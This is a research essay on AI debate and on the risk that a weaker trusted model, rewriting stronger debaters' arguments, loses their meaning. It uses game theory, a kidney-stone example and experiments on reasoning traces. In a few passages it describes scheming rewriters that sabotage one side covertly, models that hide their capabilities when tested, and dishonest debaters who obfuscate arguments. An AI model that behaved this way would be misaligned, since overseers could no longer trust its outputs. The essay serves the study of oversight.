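# When a weaker model rewrites the arguments of stronger AI debaters

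## Neutral rewriting in AI debate, and why the rewriter is usually the weaker model

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people or programs checking their work. Two models, the debaters, argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge, either a person or another model, reads the arguments and picks an answer, and training rewards the debater who argued for it. In neutral rewriting, a third model, the rewriter, first restates both arguments in the same plain style, and the judge reads only the restatements. This is meant to help the judge weigh what each side claims and ignore how well the claims are worded. People have to trust the rewriter for this to work, and the models they have most reason to trust are usually less capable than the debaters. A less capable rewriter may spoil an expert argument that it cannot follow.

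### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the debate method. In its version, two debaters play a zero-sum game. Both see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have thought of neither point, but can weigh both after reading them. A judge might be able to supervise a more capable system in this way, because the debaters find the considerations and the judge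 only has to assess them.

AI debate depends on the claim, which Irving and colleagues state as an empirical one, that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Experiments have given mixed results. For instance, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found gains only where the judge checked a critic's claims instead of taking them as testimony.

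Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, allow the judge to be a weaker, trusted model instead of a human. Either kind of judge must reliably reward correct answers. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this among the assumptions that must hold for debate to train systems whose behaviour humans cannot efficiently assess on their own.

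### What judges reward besides the truth

Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would convince judges by bringing out subtle points, and that misleading salesmanship would not help them win. But some judges also favour formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how strongly five language models prefer formatted text when they act as judges. The test used pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and one in plain prose, shown in both orders so that position could not explain the result. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked markdown minus the share in which it picked plain prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3-70B 0.40. Only GPT-4o was close to neutral, at 0.10.

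On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators picked the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four biased judges picked it between 73% and 97% of the time. This suggests that the judges don't prefer markdown only because it is easier to read. However, two annotators is very few, markdown is only one aspect of style, and all five models date from 2024 or 2025, so a current judge could score quite differently. Making the judge reason step by step before its verdict lowered the bias but left most of it (0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). Soumik recommends that evaluators either normalise formatting before judging or tell the judge to disregard it.

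Rhetoric can sway human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of these debates, one side had a rhetorical boost: a framing planted early, needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The researchers boosted the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others, and the boosts moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that had them. That figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only boosts that had already swayed at least one of six model judges.

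Neutral rewriting could remove an argument's jargon and padding, but a faithful rewriter would keep any fallacy, because a fallacy is part of the argument's content.

### The rewriting step

Each debater writes an argument in any style it likes. The rewriter restates each argument, with instructions to keep every claim, figure, reason and degree of certainty and to change only the style. The judge reads the restatements and never sees the originals. In a debate of several rounds, the cycle repeats, and the designer has to decide whether each debater sees its opponent's original words or the restatement. Showing debaters the restatements, including those of their own arguments, gives them a chance to notice errors the rewriter introduced.

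The closest published analogue to neutral rewriting in debate is *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), which studied models that decide what remedy a bank customer should get after a complaint. Other things being equal, the models gave slightly more generous remedies when complaints were written in a college-educated or higher-status style. Priest then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each complaint in a plain, neutral, polite and chronological style before the same model decided the case. This shrank the education gap by 94% and the status gap by 87%. The facts still affected the remedy almost as much, since the difference between a complaint with a documented bank error and one that blamed the customer was 99% as large after rewriting as before.

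This is encouraging for the basic idea, with some reservations. When a second decision model read the same rewritten complaints, two of its gaps reversed direction and stayed about as large. Two auditor models compared a sample of rewrites with their originals. At least one auditor flagged a material change of fact in 6.5% of them, though both flagged one in only 0.2%. The most relevant reservation is that Priest's experiment has no capability gap, meaning a difference in skill at the subject between the writer of the original and the model that restates it. The rewriter and the main decider were the same model, and bank complaints are seldom hard to follow.

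Rewriting also does not help a judge that struggles with the content. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of model judges grading mathematics, put 72 student solutions that a judge had seriously misgraded into a standard format, keeping the logic intact. The judge still seriously misgraded 88.9% of them. The sample contained only hard cases, but untidy presentation was clearly not the main problem in most of them.

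### Why the trusted model tends to be the weaker one

The judge reads only what the rewriter writes, so a rewriter with its own goals could weaken one side's best point, and do so only in the debates that mattered. Researchers call this kind of behavior "scheming", where a model behaves well under observation while covertly pursuing something else.

One way to rule out scheming is to pick a model that is incapable of it. In *untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Buck Shlegeris argues that developers can test whether a model is capable of the strategic planning that sustained deception requires. A model that fails the test is very unlikely to be deceiving anyone, but Shlegeris knew of no other reliable way to find out whether a model that passes is deceptive. If trust comes from a test like this, confidence in a model falls as its capability rises,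 so developers can vouch only for their weaker models. Older models are also easier to trust because people have had longer to learn how they behave.

Google DeepMind has made an argument of this type for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, the company claims that the model lacks either the stealth or the awareness of its own situation that it would need to do severe harm covertly. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers note that a claim of inability avoids the harder problem of proving alignment directly. They also doubt that severe harm requires much stealth, citing the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after deploying faulty code, without any concealment.

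The same gap exists for a rewriter. Evidence that a model is too weak to scheme is evidence about its intentions. It doesn't show that the model can restate a difficult argument and, if anything, makes that less likely.

A rewriter as capable as the debaters raises similar doubts to the debaters themselves, and identical ones if it is a copy of the same model. Testing may not settle these doubts, because a model that works out it is being tested may change its behaviour and conceal what it can do, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out.

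This is only a tendency. Shlegeris expects the distinction to lapse if researchers find ways to verify alignment that don't rely on a model being weak. The capability gap also varies by subject. An old model might know as much as the debaters about kidney stones and far less about algebraic topology. Restating an argument is also easier than inventing it, and many people can explain a proof they would never have found. A large part of what needs measuring is how much easier restating is for a model.

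### How a rewrite can go wrong

Fidelity is how much of an argument's meaning a rewrite preserves, including the links between steps. A judge can sometimes use those links to check an argument without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory and reads that a certain functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that the first functor is therefore unique. The judge can see that the conclusion follows because the same words recur from line to line. If a rewriter varies the wording for readability, or drops a premise because it looks repetitive, this judge can no longer check the argument.

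A rewriter can flatten an argument by dropping a qualification, condition or step, which leaves a vaguer claim, or misrender it by changing its meaning. It can also fail to rewrite at all, by returning the original almost unchanged, refusing, or giving its own answer to the question. A person or a simple program can often catch these outright failures. Flattened and misrendered arguments are harder to catch because they still read well, and a judge who never sees the original has no sign that anything was lost or changed.

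### A constructed example

This example uses real figures in a made-up debate. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared treatments for kidney stones. It counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Treatment A is open surgery. Treatment B, which was newer at the time, is percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes the stone through a small puncture in the back. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) gives the results by stone size.

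| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Stones under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Stones of 2 cm or more | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

(Glymour's table prints 235 where this one has 234, but the percentage beside it and the column total both imply 234.)

Suppose the question is which treatment gives a patient the better chance of success. The debater for B has a simple argument, that B succeeded in 83% of cases and A in 78%, and a less skilled reader can restate all of it. The argument is wrong, because A did better on both small stones and large ones. B has the higher total because doctors gave it mostly to the easy cases; 77% of B's patients had small stones, against 25% of A's. Applying each treatment's success rates to the same mix of patients, all 700 together, gives about 83% for A and 78% for B, the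 reverse of the original totals. This argument for A is sophisticated in the sense used here, because it depends on several linked steps and a less skilled reader could not check it unaided.

A faithful restatement of the case for A might run:

> Treatment A succeeded more often than Treatment B with small stones (93% against 87%) and with large stones (73% against 69%). Treatment B has the higher overall success rate because most of its patients had small stones, which are easier to treat. The overall rate therefore does not show which treatment works better for a given patient.

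The style is as flat as anyone could wish, and every link is there. A careful judge can check the two comparisons, see why the total points the other way, and choose A. A flattened version might run:

> The overall figures may be incomplete, since results also depend on stone size. Treatment A can be a good choice for some patients.

Nothing in this is false. But the judge now has a definite number on one side and a general caution on the other, and would probably choose B. A misrendered version might run:

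> Treatment A works better for large stones and Treatment B works better for small ones. Treatment B has the higher total because most of its patients had small stones.

This mistake is the most damaging of the three, and a rewriter that half understood the original could easily make it. It seems to explain the total neatly, and it concedes half the case to the other side. A judge with the table could catch it, but without the table a judge would conclude that B suits patients with small stones, which is backwards. Almost any rewriter, by contrast, would preserve "83 beats 78".

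### Two questions

A weaker rewriter is a serious problem for debate only if two conditions hold. First, its rewrites must become less faithful when it cannot follow the argument. This is plausible but not certain, since a cautious rewriter might copy the steps it does not understand. Second, the loss of fidelity must hurt the correct side more. If both sides lose about equally, the judge has less information but is not biased towards the wrong answer.

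The kidney-stone case puts the sophisticated argument on the correct side by design, which makes the second condition look more obvious than it is. Wrong answers can also have sophisticated arguments behind them, and removing the sophistication from those arguments would help the judge. Experiments should therefore measure the sophistication penalty, which is the share of wins that the side with the sophisticated argument loses because of rewriting, separately from any general effect of rewriting on accuracy.

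The evidence on both questions is indirect. No published experiment appears to have placed a weaker rewriter between stronger debaters and a judge and then recorded who won. Existing studies cover parts of this setup, such as models paraphrasing each other's reasoning or weak judges reading debates in the debaters' own words.

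## What theory says about a rewriter that loses meaning

A rewriter stands between a source of information and someone who has to act on it. Statisticians showed in the early 1950s that such an intermediary can never help an ideal decision maker. Economists later found cases where a noisy intermediary does help, because an expert with a stake in the decision may reveal more through an unreliable channel than a reliable one. Debate is closer to the statisticians' case, except that real judges are far from ideal.

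### Garbling and the ideal judge

Suppose a doctor chooses a treatment using a clerk's copy of a blood test result, and the clerk sometimes makes errors. If the errors depend only on what the test sheet says, the copy is a "garbling" of the original. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another, and in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. As *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) states the theorem, one source is at least as good as another for every agent, whatever the agent's goals or decision, if and only if the second is a garbling of the first.

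Half of this is easy to see, because a doctor with the original sheet could always copy it out carelessly and act on the copy, so the original can't be less useful than the copy. Similarly, by the data-processing inequality, if the truth affects the rewrite only through the argument, the rewrite contains no more information about the truth than the argument does.

An ideal judge would therefore never benefit from neutral rewriting, and would do worse whenever the lost meaning was relevant to the verdict. There are two ways to avoid this conclusion.

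One is a rewriter that draws on its own knowledge. If knowledge that a drug trial was retracted affects how it restates an argument, the rewrite can contain information that the argument lacked. The rewriter's instructions sensibly forbid this, because a rewriter that adds its own knowledge acts as a second judge, and nobody reads its reasoning.

The other is a judge who isn't ideal. According to *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023), if extra information can hurt an agent, that agent isn't maximising expected utility by Bayesian reasoning. The model judges that favour markdown and the people swayed by jargon in debates about detective stories both look like such agents, and a rewriter can help them by removing the markdown and the jargon. A rewriter can also help a judge who lacks the skill or time to extract the information in an argument. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational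 Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) measures information relative to what an observer can compute. On this measure, processing can create information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. For example, translating a Hungarian proof into English makes it usable to a judge who reads only English.

If the rewriter adds nothing of its own and the debaters don't change what they write, rewriting can help only because the judge is imperfect. Better judges therefore have less to gain from it, and they also stand to lose more because they could have used more of what the rewriter dropped.

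### When noise helps

Blackwell's theorem holds the source fixed, but debaters may write differently once they know about the rewriter. Economists have studied a similar effect in "cheap talk", where an informed party sends messages that don't directly affect either side's payoff to someone who must act. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) traces the idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. One player sends the pigeon in only one of two possible situations. If it arrives, the other player knows the situation. If it doesn't, it may have got lost or never been sent. The sender is willing to use the pigeon only because of this doubt, so reliable messages would have conveyed nothing in this game.

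Blume and colleagues work this out for an expert who advises a decision maker. The truth is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only the expert knows it. The decision maker wants an action equal to the truth and loses the square of the difference between them. The expert wants the action to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, the bias. An expert who could name exact numbers would exaggerate, so in equilibrium the expert's message conveys only a range that contains the truth. With a bias of 0.1, the best equilibrium has two ranges, divided at 0.3, and the decision maker's average loss is 37/1200, or about 0.0308.

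If the channel replaces one message in 126 with a random one, an equilibrium with three ranges, divided at 0.04 and 0.32, becomes possible. Without noise, these ranges would not be an equilibrium. The lowest message would lead to an action of 0.02, so an expert who knew the truth was just under 0.04, and wanted an action of nearly 0.14, would claim the truth was in the middle range and get 0.18, which is closer. With noise, experts in the lowest range spread their reports over almost all the available messages, so nearly every error looks like one of their reports. One in six of these messages is then an error, so the decision maker raises the action to 0.10, and the expert no longer gains by exaggerating. The average loss falls to 36/1200.

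Blume and colleagues split the change into three parts. The finer ranges add 0.0028, the information lost in actual errors subtracts 0.0004, and a further 0.0015 is lost because the decision maker can't tell which messages are errors and has to hedge.

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) shows that this scheme, with the right amount of noise, matches the best any neutral mediator could achieve. It also shows that a mediator who only relays or censors messages adds nothing, because the expert could have done the censoring. A mediator improves on several rounds of direct conversation only if the bias is between 1/8 and 1/2. Above 1/2, communication is useless with or without a mediator.

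Little of this carries over to debate. The expert in these models partly shares the decision maker's interests, since both want a higher action when the truth is higher. A debater arguing for a wrong answer wants the judge to pick it however wrong it is, which is more like the expert whose bias is too large for any mediator to help. Debaters also give reasons that a judge can check, whereas cheap-talk messages mean only what the players' strategies make them mean. Finally, errors in the basic model affect all messages equally. Blume and colleagues extend their result to error rates that vary with the message, but the expert can then choose a message for its error rate. A debater with a weak case could likewise write something that the rewriter is likely to muddle.

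Two parts of the theory do seem to apply. A judge who can't tell damaged restatements from faithful ones has to hedge on all of them, and in the worked example hedging did more than three times as much harm as the errors. Debaters also have reason to plan for damage. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) includes a sender who expects the receiver to get some less informative version of the message and prepares for the worst one. A debater who thought this way would choose an argument that could still win after a poor rewrite, which would often be a simple argument even if it wasn't the right one.

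### A model of survival

Some invented numbers show how much depends on which side's argument the rewriter damages. Say that an argument survives if the judge can still use it after rewriting. The judge is right 80% of the time when both arguments survive, 95% when only the correct side's does, 30% when only the wrong side's does, and 50% when neither does. Without rewriting, rhetoric holds the judge to 70%. If the correct side's argument survives with probability *p* and the wrong side's with probability *q*, independently, then

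accuracy = 0.80*pq* + 0.95*p*(1 − *q*) + 0.30(1 − *p*)*q* + 0.50(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

| Correct side survives | Wrong side survives | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 82.5% | 82.5% | 74.0% |
| 70% | 95% | 65.8% |
| 95% | 70% | 82.1% |

The last three rows have the same average survival rate. When both sides lose meaning equally, the judge still does better than the 70% it manages without rewriting, as it would at any survival rate above about 70%. When the loss falls mainly on the correct side, rewriting does more harm than the rhetoric it removes. If the correct side has the sophisticated argument, the 8.2-point drop from the second row to the third is the sophistication penalty in this model. If the wrong side's argument survives 95% of the time, the correct side's must survive about 78% of the time for rewriting to break even.

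In the last row, the wrong side has the sophisticated argument, and rewriting helps more than a perfectly faithful rewriter would. If each side has the sophisticated argument in half the debates, the two effects almost cancel and average accuracy is again 74.0%. Rewriting would lower accuracy overall only if the correct side had the sophisticated argument in more than about 74% of debates. That condition is demanding, but perhaps less than it looks, because people use debate for questions that a judge is likely to get wrong unaided, and the obvious argument is probably wrong in many of those.

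The break-even point is sensitive to how much rhetoric lowers accuracy. The model assumes 10 points, which is a high estimate, since even the selected boosts in the detective-story experiment moved verdicts by less. If rhetoric lowers accuracy by only 5 points, the correct side's argument has to survive rewriting about 88% of the time instead of 78%.

The model also treats a damaged argument as missing. This understates the harm of misrendering, which can make an argument help the other side, as when the rewriter misrendered the kidney-stone argument and conceded half its case.

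### Why longer arguments are at more risk

A more sophisticated argument has more steps that a rewriter can get wrong. Suppose a rewriter preserves each step with 98% probability, errors are independent, and the argument fails if any step fails. A 3-step argument then survives 94% of the time (0.98³) and a 20-step argument 67% (0.98²⁰). If the longer argument is on the correct side, the survival model gives an accuracy of about 64%, compared with 70% without rewriting. Raising the fidelity per step only slightly, to 98.8%, would bring accuracy back to 70%.

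Independence is a strong assumption, because a rewriter that misunderstands one concept will probably mishandle every step that uses it. The 20-step argument survives 98% of the time if the errors always occur together, but only 60% of the time if they never do. The rewriter is also likely to get the hardest steps wrong more often than the easy ones, so a single average for fidelity could mislead in either direction.

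How the steps support the conclusion matters as much as how many there are. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) use fractional block sensitivity to measure how fragile a conclusion is to errors in the claims beneath it. Roughly, it is high when someone could overturn the conclusion while leaving each claim very likely to be right. If the conclusion needs all of *n* claims to be true, the sensitivity is *n*. If it needs only a majority of studies to support it, and two thirds do, the sensitivity is 4 however many studies there are, because overturning the conclusion means flipping a quarter of the supporting studies, or a sixth of all the studies.

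Multiplying the sensitivity by the error rate per claim gives an upper limit on the chance that the conclusion flips, even if errors cluster in the worst possible way. At an error rate of 2%, the limit is 40% for a chain of 20 steps and 8% for a conclusion based on the majority of studies. Li and colleagues study false claims, which differ slightly from claims that a rewriter has spoiled, but the arithmetic is the same. A weak rewriter therefore endangers a mathematical proof more than a literature review of the same length.

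### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Defenders of debate have a good reply to the arithmetic of long chains. They argue that the judge doesn't need the whole chain. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. One debater wrote the code, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation. The second answers that the live system runs a different version from the one documented, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

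A weak rewriter could handle most of that exchange. In a chain of 20 steps, five rounds of halving are enough to isolate a single disputed step. If every round must keep its meaning, and the rewriter preserves each one 98% of the time, the whole exchange comes through intact 90% of the time, compared with 67% for rewriting all 20 steps. If the debaters see each other's original words and the judge needs only the last claim, the success rate is 98%.

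But this depends on the honest debater being able to find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems, with human judges. It found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

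Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could see that factoring is the harder problem. In their general recipe, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues from it, and repeats this until there are enough false premises to support anything.

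Rewriting makes this problem worse. The only difference between an honest argument and an obfuscated one is that every step the judge checks in the honest one is correct, rather than almost every step, and a rewriter that spoils one step in fifty would blur that difference. In the partial honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew up, with around 30 claims each and less than half of the argument written out, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about an individual claim to side with the honest debater. A weak rewriter could easily introduce more than 1% doubt about a claim.

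Later protocols avoid obfuscation by rejecting fragile arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have one debater break a claim into sub-claims while the other only assigns a probability to each. The first debater must then show where those probabilities are wrong, and loses on average if neither debater can find a flaw. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the second debater can object that the breakdown is too sensitive. If it doesn't object, it picks a sub-claim at random, weighted towards those that matter most, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If the sensitivity is at most ρ at each of *d* levels, a single run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, and repeated runs bring that probability close to 1.

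Both methods already reject some correct arguments, including many of the long chains that a weak rewriter would spoil, so in those cases the rewriter does no further harm. But because the protocol is run many times, even rare rewriting errors matter. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a liar might be caught in only one run in 64. If the rewriter spoils the final claim in one run in 50, an honest debater would have only a 27% chance of getting through 64 runs without an apparent mistake. The judge would therefore have to tolerate some failures, and would need to know the rewriter's error rate precisely to tell the honest debater from the liar.

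Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can be justifiably confident of far more than they can prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, because expert concepts compress an argument and experts often trust those concepts from experience. A three-step expert argument might run to dozens of steps when spelled out for a lay judge. The rewriter either receives the long version, which has more steps it could drop, or receives the short one and has to work with concepts it may not have.

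### Whether the judge or the rewriter sets the limit

An argument affects the verdict as it should only if the rewriter preserves it and the judge can follow it. When the judge is weaker than the rewriter, the judge couldn't have followed much of what the rewriter loses, so a better rewriter would improve verdicts only slightly. An expert judge can follow more than the rewriter preserves, so the rewriter's ability limits how much the arguments can help. Rewriting does the most harm when a specialist judges a specialist argument restated by a weak model, especially if rhetoric never swayed that specialist much.

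Some judges seem to limit a debate system's accuracy even without a rewriter. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate before reading a debate, at 84.85% and 85.26%. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 rose to 90.40% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 78.95%. The fall could be due to chance (p = .068), and stronger judges are now available. Still, the result suggests that two judges with similar knowledge can differ in how well they use a debate, so a judge's accuracy without a debate is a poor guide to which component limits the system. The debaters' strength matters too. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate, in which every method succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

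The rewriter's losses can do harm even when the judge is weak. A judge who can't follow the terms may still rely on repeated wording, as in the category-theory example. Flattening also hides the judge's own ignorance. Sensible judges who can't make sense of an original know that they haven't understood it and may ask for more, but a smooth, vague restatement may leave them thinking that they understood the argument and that it was weak.

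The judge and the rewriter might most commonly be the same trusted model, or two models of similar strength. The rewriter would then lose relatively little that the judge could have used, though following an argument and restating it are different skills. A rewriter clearly stronger than the judge can help more, because it can turn arguments the judge could not use into ones it can. But if people trust the stronger model, they could have it judge the debate instead, unless they want a person to have the final say.

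### Correcting for the damage

A judge who knows that the rewriter confuses correct arguments more often than wrong ones could allow for it. Suppose, as in the third row of the table, that the rewriter confuses 30% of correct arguments and 5% of wrong ones. The odds are then 6 to 1 that a confused restatement came from a correct argument, and about 8 to 1 if the opponent's restatement is clear. A judge who picked the confused side whenever only one side was confused, and otherwise judged as before, would be right about 82% of the time instead of 65.8%.

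That is better than the 80% the same judge gets when no meaning is lost. The judge can tell from the confusion which side had the sophisticated argument, and in this example that side is always right. Blackwell's theorem still holds, because an ideal judge could have recognized the sophisticated argument in the original.

The correction works only for damage the judge can recognise. Blume and colleagues improve communication by making nearly all errors look like one kind of message, so the receiver can trust the others completely. A rewriter that reliably marked the passages it couldn't interpret would have a similar effect. If it instead turns those passages into fluent prose without marking them, the judge can't tell which clear restatements are wrong and has to doubt them all a little.

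The correction also fails once debaters learn about it. If the judge favours confused arguments, a debater with a wrong answer will try to be confusing. Once wrong arguments come out confused 30% of the time, as right ones do, confusion is no longer evidence for either side, and a judge who ignores it is right about 70% of the time, the same as without rewriting. If wrong arguments always come out confused and the judge still applies the old rule, accuracy falls to 15%. The judge would then have to stop favouring confusion, which would give debaters a reason to write clearly again. To keep the correction up to date, the judge would have to regularly test the rewriter on current debaters' arguments in debates with known answers.

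## Experiments on following and paraphrasing another model's reasoning

The harm a weak rewriter does depends on how often it preserves arguments it can't follow. That rate can't be derived from theory, but two kinds of experiment come close to measuring it. In one, a weaker model receives part of a stronger model's reasoning and has to finish it. In the other, a model paraphrases some reasoning, and researchers check whether the paraphrase keeps the meaning or whether a model using it still gets the right answer.

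Both kinds of experiment use reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. A trace is a rough draft, with false starts and second thoughts, while a debater writes for a reader, so results on traces apply only loosely to debate arguments.

### Finishing a stronger model's solution

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether weaker models can build on correct reasoning that they would rarely have produced themselves. They gave each weaker model eight attempts at every problem and kept the problems it solved at most once. They then took stronger models' traces for these problems (from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and QwQ-32B), cut them off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length, and put the opening at the start of the weaker model's reasoning. The weaker model continued from there to an answer.

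Seeing part of a stronger model's reasoning helped little on mathematics problems that all ten models in this test had failed. Averaged over the four lengths of reasoning provided, success rates ranged from 3.0% to 9.2%. Even with 80% of the reasoning, the best model solved only 14.2%. Success rates were higher, from 19.7% to 35.0%, on each model's own list of failed problems, which included some that other models could solve.

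The unfamiliar style of the openings doesn't explain these scores. When Li and Goyal repeated the test on problems that each model had solved in all eight attempts, the models succeeded 98.1% to 99.7% of the time. So the openings did no harm, but this doesn't show that the models followed them, because a model that ignored the opening would have done about as well.

Even the higher scores overstate the models' ability, because an average of 18.6% of the openings already contained the correct answer, and the average score on the models' own lists was only 26.7%. Some models also abandoned correct answers they had been given. When R1-Qwen-1.5B received 80% of a trace, that text contained the correct answer 46.2% of the time, but the model finished with the right answer only 43.0% of the time. Li and Goyal report that models often failed to recognise correct reasoning, rejected its answer and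 followed a wrong line of reasoning instead.

Scores on coding problems were much higher, reaching up to 47.3% on the problems that every model in that test had failed. To measure how much the weaker model's own reasoning contributed, Li and Goyal also made the models answer right after the opening, without reasoning further. On the problems it had failed, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.4% when it continued the reasoning and 46.7% when it answered at once. R1-Qwen-1.5B scored 40.1% and 39.6% respectively, and with the longest openings it scored higher when it answered at once.

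A rewriter has an easier job than these models had, because it receives the whole proof and only has to put it into different words, while a model given 80% of a proof still has to find the other 20%. These scores are therefore closer to a worst case than an estimate of how well a rewriter would do. If the models had completed most of the hard problems, there would be little reason to worry about weak rewriters. They didn't, so the concern remains, but this test can't measure how serious it is.

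The rejected answers are the most worrying result for neutral rewriting. A rewriter that mistakes a correct step for an error might "fix" it and so misrepresent the argument. The models in this experiment were trying to solve the problem, so they had a reason to reject steps that seemed wrong. A rewriter told to keep every claim has less reason to change them, but it may sometimes do so anyway.

Li and Goyal also tested models by interrupting their reasoning with the start of their own reasoning about a different problem. On mathematics problems that all 15 models could reliably solve, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. The model with the highest benchmark average, AM-Thinking-32B, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. A rewriter faces a different kind of distraction, but these results are a reason not to choose one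 by its benchmark scores. Keeping the model's original opening paragraph, which usually restated the question, improved recovery for 12 of the 15 models. A rewriter might similarly do better if it sees the question under debate along with the arguments.

Some of the weakness may come from how developers train these models. Li and Goyal further trained two small models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the models' success at continuing a stronger model's reasoning rose by 8 to 9 points, though the training did not target that skill directly.

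### Whose reasoning is easiest to follow

How easily a weak model can follow an argument also depends on which model wrote it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, increasingly long openings of traces from 12 reasoning models. They scored each reasoning model by how often the small models reached the right answer, averaged over all lengths.

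More accurate writers tended to be slightly less helpful (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy of the 12 on the problems, at 81%, but ranked 11th for helpfulness. The abstract's claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest is too strong, because Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were close behind GPT-OSS-120B in accuracy and ranked first and third for helpfulness.

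The models that wrote helpful traces were mostly long-winded. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 repeated themselves and often doubled back, whereas GPT-OSS-120B was concise. Length didn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for it (a correlation of 0.73 with the original ranking). They think a short trace can leave out steps that a strong model can easily fill in but a weak one can't. The ranking also partly predicted how well weak models could verify traces in mathematics and logic, though it was less predictive for traces that relied on facts. This suggests that missing steps also hinder models that only have to check the reasoning.

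This is a problem for rewriting, because debaters usually have a length limit and a reason to look polished. Their arguments may resemble GPT-OSS-120B's concise traces more than Kimi-K2-Thinking's rambling ones. Training can push a model to write for weaker readers, but without it, the expert arguments a rewriter receives are likely to be compressed.

In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested hints even more compressed than a short trace. They extracted general strategies, such as setting up coordinates or looking for similar triangles, from solutions to 4,895 hard problems, then gave them to two small models one at a time. How often a strategy appeared in the solutions did not reliably predict whether it helped. Similar triangles and prime factorisation worked better as hints when they came from human solutions, while case analysis and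 coordinates often worked better when they came from model-written ones. Liang and colleagues note that human strategies tend to be brief and to rely on unstated steps. A rewriter could therefore keep the name of a strategy and still give a weak judge nothing it can use.

When all the models can solve a problem, the model that continues the reasoning matters far more than the model that started it. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, had one model write a solution, cut it off about 30% of the way through and tampered with the text. A second model then continued the solution. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the second model was right in at least five of eight attempts.

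| Model that finishes | Opening by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Opening by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Opening by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

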